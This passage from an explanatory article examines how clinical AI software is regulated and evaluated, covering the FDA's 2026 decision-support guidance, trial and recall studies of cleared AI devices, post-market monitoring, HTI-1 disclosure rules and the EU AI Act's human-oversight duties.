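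- It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart tracing or continuous glucose readings.
- It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or clinical guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional, not a patient, and does not replace or direct that person's judgement.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that he or she does not rely mainly on the software.

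The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and corrected it on 29 January. Under the 2022 version, software that gave a single recommendation failed the third condition. The FDA now says it will not enforce device requirements against such software if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the agency also dropped its statement that risk scores fail the third condition. They call it unusual for the FDA to have made changes this large without asking for public comment.

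Lawyers disagree about how much the January revisions changed. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) describes them as a significant shift, and reports that the next day the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) concludes that the FDA softened its position on single recommendations but kept its overall approach.

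For hospital alerts, Covington's reading fits better. The National Law Review reports that the FDA no longer treats time-critical decision-making as a reason to fail the third condition. But under the fourth condition, the agency still considers urgent software a device, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its output. Software has to meet all four conditions to avoid being classed as a device, so an urgent alert remains one.

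In one of its examples, the FDA says it does not intend to enforce device rules against software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicted an event in the next 24 hours, the FDA would regulate it. Its examples of devices also include any software that raises an alarm for sepsis or uses hourly pulse and oxygen readings to warn of deterioration.

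### Why many hospital risk scores were never reviewed

Going by those examples, Epic's sepsis model and deterioration index both look like devices. Yet hospitals adopted the sepsis model without FDA clearance, and Yale ran the unreviewed deterioration index for years alongside the cleared Rothman Index.

Timing is part of the explanation, since Epic released the sepsis model in 2018, when the Cures Act was less than two years old and the FDA had not yet published final guidance on it. Review also depends on companies applying, and a company that considers its product exempt doesn't apply, so the FDA has no file to review. The guidance creates no legal duties, so to force an application the agency would have to argue that the product is a device under the Act itself. The vendor might reply that the product only displays a score and that the hospital decides when to raise an alarm.

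Another part of the Cures Act excludes administrative software from FDA oversight entirely, including software for population health management and for analyzing past insurance claims to predict future use of services. That description closely fits the care-management algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness.

Clearance would not necessarily have identified the better score at Yale, where the Rothman Index did no better than NEWS.

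The FDA's emphasis on urgency makes sense for alerts, because people rely more on automation when they are rushed. But long-range risk estimates are harder to check at the bedside than alerts, however much time a doctor has. By concentrating on urgent outputs, the FDA leaves clinicians to check some of the predictions they are least able to test.

The FDA tries to compensate by recommending that developers explain how they built the software, which patients they tested it on and what data are missing for the patient in question. One of its examples is software, trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites, that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The FDA considers it a device only because the developer does not disclose enough about the inputs, the test data and the reasons for each suggestion. If the developer disclosed more, the same software could avoid review without becoming any more accurate.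 No FDA reviewer would then check the disclosures in advance, and few doctors would have time to check them.

### Three devices out of 1,357

Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for trials of each of the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. They linked 34 devices (2.5%) to a registered trial. Twelve of the 34 had results on the trial register, 12 had a peer-reviewed publication, and three had been evaluated on patient-centred outcomes, such as death, serious illness or the ability to live independently.

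Most of the 34 trials could not have shown whether patients benefited, because in 28 of them the main measure was diagnostic accuracy or another stand-in for health. Nine enrolled fewer than 100 people, and only nine reported results for any subgroup. Companies sponsored 32 of them. Abulibdeh and colleagues describe all 34 as prospective, but their table lists four as retrospective, so the correct number of prospective trials may be 30.

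The search could also have missed trials, because the researchers found registrations through links in the FDA's summaries of each device, which is a poor way to find a trial that began after clearance. Manufacturers may have unpublished studies too. The true number of devices tested in trials is therefore probably above 34, though it would have to be many times higher to change the overall conclusion.

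How worrying the figure is depends on what the devices do, but the researchers did not sort them by risk or by how independently they act. Of the 1,357 devices, 1,059 are for radiology. Some radiology software only makes an image less grainy or measures the size of an organ, and accuracy is a reasonable test for that. Software that decides which patients a doctor sees first needs to be tested for more than accuracy. The study also doesn't compare these devices with ones that don't use AI, many of which reach the market through the same 510(k) procedure without a trial.

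One of the paper's examples of failure is the Epic sepsis model, which hospitals adopted without clearance. It is therefore a better argument for reviewing more software than for reviewing cleared devices more strictly.

Abulibdeh and colleagues propose that developers gather evidence in stages, as drug developers do. Before clearance, developers would test the software on varied past data and report results by demographic group. Around the time of clearance, they would run a prospective study of at least 500 people, and afterwards a trial of at least 2,000 that measures patient outcomes. The order is sensible, but 2,000 people is too few for many products. With 1,000 patients in each group and a 10% death rate, a trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to about 6.5%, a far larger effect than Yale claims for eCART. In breast screening, at the rates in MASAI, a trial of 2,000 women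 would include about three interval cancers. A regulator would do better to set the size of each trial by how common the outcome is.

### Recalls and missing validation

In a recall, a company corrects or removes a product that has a fault or breaks the rules. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 cleared AI devices to the FDA's recall records in November 2024. They found 182 recalls involving 60 devices (6.3%), mostly for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices.

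Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval, 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for manufacturer type, clearance year and medical specialty. Lee and colleagues identified validation from the FDA's public summaries, so some of these devices may have had validation studies that the summaries left out.

A later analysis of largely the same devices found a weaker link. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices up to August 2024 and found that companies had recalled 43 of them.

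| Devices | Number | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical performance study reported | 505 | 2.6% |
| No clinical performance study | 218 | 7.8% |
| Information on studies missing | 180 | 7.2% |
| Software only | 664 | 2.1% |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 12.1% |

Devices with missing study information had three times the raw recall rate of devices with a study. After adjustment, they had only 1.39 times the hazard of a recall, with a 95% credible interval of 0.84 to 3.52. For a typical radiology device that combines software and hardware, the model's estimated chance of a recall within a year was 3.7% with a study and 4.9% without one, and the intervals overlapped almost entirely. Ren and colleagues still list missing study information among the most significant factors because they included any factor with at least an 80% probability of raising the risk.

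Hardware may explain part of the difference between the two analyses, because Ren and colleagues adjusted for it and Lee and colleagues did not. Suppose companies recall 12% of devices with hardware and 2% of those without, regardless of testing. If half of the untested devices include hardware but only 15% of the tested ones do, the recall rates will be 7% for untested devices and 3.5% for tested ones, so testing would seem to halve recalls even though it had no effect.

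But Ren and colleagues may have adjusted for too much. Their model also includes safety problems reported after launch. If poor testing leads to more problems, and those problems lead to recalls, holding the problems constant hides part of the effect of poor testing. The true link probably lies between the two results.

A reported study does not guarantee quality, either. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), whose data Ren and colleagues used, found in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* that 13 of the 43 recalled devices had a reported clinical study. Only four of those studies included details of their design.

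Neither analysis measures harm to patients. Suppose one program shows the wrong units, a technician notices within a week, and the company recalls 5,000 copies before anyone is hurt. Another program misses slightly more cancers in older women than in younger ones, but nobody compares the groups, so there is no recall and women are harmed for years. The first program would look much worse in the recall data. Lee and colleagues also counted a recall once for every device it covered, so one fault could appear several times. They left out software updates that companies had not labelled as recalls.

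A high recall rate can be a sign that people are watching for faults. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investor pressure may lead to hasty launches. Large companies may also have more customers, which makes it more likely that someone will find a fault.

### Watching devices after launch

The FDA collects reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions in a database called MAUDE. Manufacturers must report these events, and doctors may choose to. Ren and colleagues could match only 52 of their 903 devices, about 6%, to any MAUDE report. They also searched safety notices from 18 European countries. For 22 of the 43 recalled devices, they found no matching report in either source.

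Some of those reports may exist under a different product name. Still, reporting depends on somebody recognising that the software was at fault, which is often hard. If a radiologist and an AI tool both miss a tumour, the hospital will probably record a late diagnosis, not a malfunction. MAUDE also does not record how often hospitals use each device, so nobody can calculate a rate from its reports or tell whether a device with many reports is dangerous or just widely used.

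Routine measurement can find faults that nobody reports. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, compared the performance of four clinical AI systems before and after a large healthcare organisation deployed them. No one had changed the models, but none kept its original performance. Calibration, the match between predicted and actual risk, usually declined first. If a calibrated model gives each of 100 patients a 20% risk, about 20 of them should fall ill. The systems became worse at ranking patients by risk only later, so a hospital that tracked only the AUROC, which measures ranking, would have noticed the decline late.

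The decline was more closely associated with changes in how staff recorded data than with changes in the patients. Missing and delayed inputs were an early sign, and a hospital can count those every day without waiting to learn who became ill. Kopanitsa studied only four unnamed systems in one organisation and did not measure whether patients came to harm, but the daily count is easy enough to be worth doing anyway.

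The FDA has asked organisations how they evaluate AI devices after deployment, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). On 18 November 2026 Marcus Schabacker, who heads the patient safety non-profit ECRI, announced that the FDA had given ECRI a contract to help develop a method for such evaluations. ECRI is looking for hospitals to help measure how devices perform over time. Schabacker gave no timetable, contract value or hospital names. He said ECRI's existing network for reporting device problems now covers AI and has begun to receive reports.

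The reporting network will have the same weakness as MAUDE because both rely on people noticing a fault. The measurement project could avoid this weakness if ECRI also checks patients for whom the software raised no alarm. Schabacker wants hospitals to audit their human reviewers as well. He argued that a hospital can require a clinician to look at every X-ray and still not know how often clinicians catch serious errors. He also urged hospitals to decide before launch who can take a device offline.

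### Federal rules on disclosing how models were built

Another federal rule, HTI-1, covers software that the FDA may never review. The US Department of Health and Human Services finalized the rule in December 2023. Since January 2025, companies that make certified health record systems have had to give users 31 pieces of information about any predictive model they supply with those systems, including the model's purpose, its training data, and how the developer tested its accuracy and fairness.

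A hospital can use this information to ask better questions before it switches a model on. For the first Epic sepsis model, it could have asked why the label came from billing records. However, HTI-1 gives the information to the software's users, not to the public. It also sets no minimum standard of accuracy, so a company can comply by accurately describing a poor model.

In December 2025 the department proposed to remove these requirements as part of a wider effort to cut the burden on developers. They remain in place unless a final rule removes them. Removing them would leave hospitals more dependent on what vendors choose to tell them, particularly about models that the FDA does not review.

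### The European Union and the UK

In the EU, private organisations called notified bodies do much of the work that the FDA does in the US. National authorities designate them, and manufacturers cannot sell most medical software that informs diagnosis or treatment until a notified body has assessed it. The manufacturer chooses the notified body and pays its fees, so a strict body could lose business to a more lenient one. This makes notified bodies less clearly external than the FDA.

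The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply alongside device law. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or override an output, and stop the system. Article 26 covers the organisations that use these systems. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) explain in *The EU AI Act* that hospitals will have to follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, keep logs and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A breach of the main duties for high-risk systems can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

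This comes close to the conditions for meaningful oversight that van de Sande and his co-authors set out, but does not mention time. A regulator could treat time as part of the necessary support. Naming an overseer also doesn't show how many errors that person catches. A hospital could measure that by slipping a few known errors into its training cases each year.

These duties are not yet in force. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law took effect on 27 July. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), that law postpones the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, which should include most medical devices. Device law still applies in the meantime, so the delay affects the new human oversight rules more than the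 checks before sale.

The delay will help patients only if hospitals use it to prepare, and many need the extra time. Dennstädt and colleagues cite a study for the European Commission in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act.

In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency set up a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 to advise on new rules. The commission can only make recommendations, so the agency and ministers decide whether to change what companies must prove.

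### More review or less

More review could catch hidden faults before they spread to many hospitals, but it takes time and money, and patients may miss out on a useful tool while they wait. According to Covington, critics of the FDA's 2022 guidance, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that it imposed conditions with no clear basis in law and held back new products. When the FDA revised the guidance, Commissioner Makary said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

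Invented numbers show how these considerations trade off. Suppose hospitals would use each new product for five years. A good product prevents 10 deaths a year, and a bad one causes 10. Review takes a year, stops 60% of the bad products and never stops a good one. The delay costs 10 lives for each good product. For each bad product, review saves 50 lives if it stops the product and 10 if it only delays it, or 34 on average. If q is the share of products that are bad, review saves more lives than it costs when:

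34q > 10(1 − q)

This is true if more than about 23% of products are bad. If the review took three months instead of a year, the threshold would fall to about 7%. Making review faster can therefore strengthen the case for having it.

So few products have been tested on patient outcomes that nobody knows the real value of q or how many deaths delay causes. People who want less review often assume that most products work, while those who want more review often assume that many don't. Many products may do neither good nor harm, in which case review mainly saves hospitals money and staff time.

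Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that a product may be out of date by the time its outcome trial ends, as happened with the version of Transpara that MASAI tested. Developers also have little reason to pay for such trials, since investors reward clearance and insurers often cover cleared devices whether or not they improve health. Insurers could change this by paying more for products with good evidence. The AMA favours matching FDA oversight to risk, at least for generative AI.

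Lee and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the FDA grants clearances that expire unless the company supplies confirming data. This suits software better than implants, because a hospital can switch off a program but cannot easily remove thousands of faulty hip joints. Patients would get useful products without a long wait, and bad ones would not stay on sale indefinitely. Companies would have to agree before launch on the outcome to be measured and the deadline. Otherwise, they could keep asking for extensions while hospitals came to depend on the product.

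None of the studies of clearance and recalls described here compares patients' health under stricter and looser review. Abulibdeh and colleagues counted trials, while Lee and Ren and their colleagues counted recalls. The FDA's January 2026 revision offers a chance to make that comparison. Researchers could identify the kinds of software that no longer face enforcement, then compare patient outcomes at hospitals that adopt them with outcomes at similar hospitals that use reviewed products for the same purpose. They would first need to know which hospitals use which software, so a public register of clinical AI in use would be a good first step.
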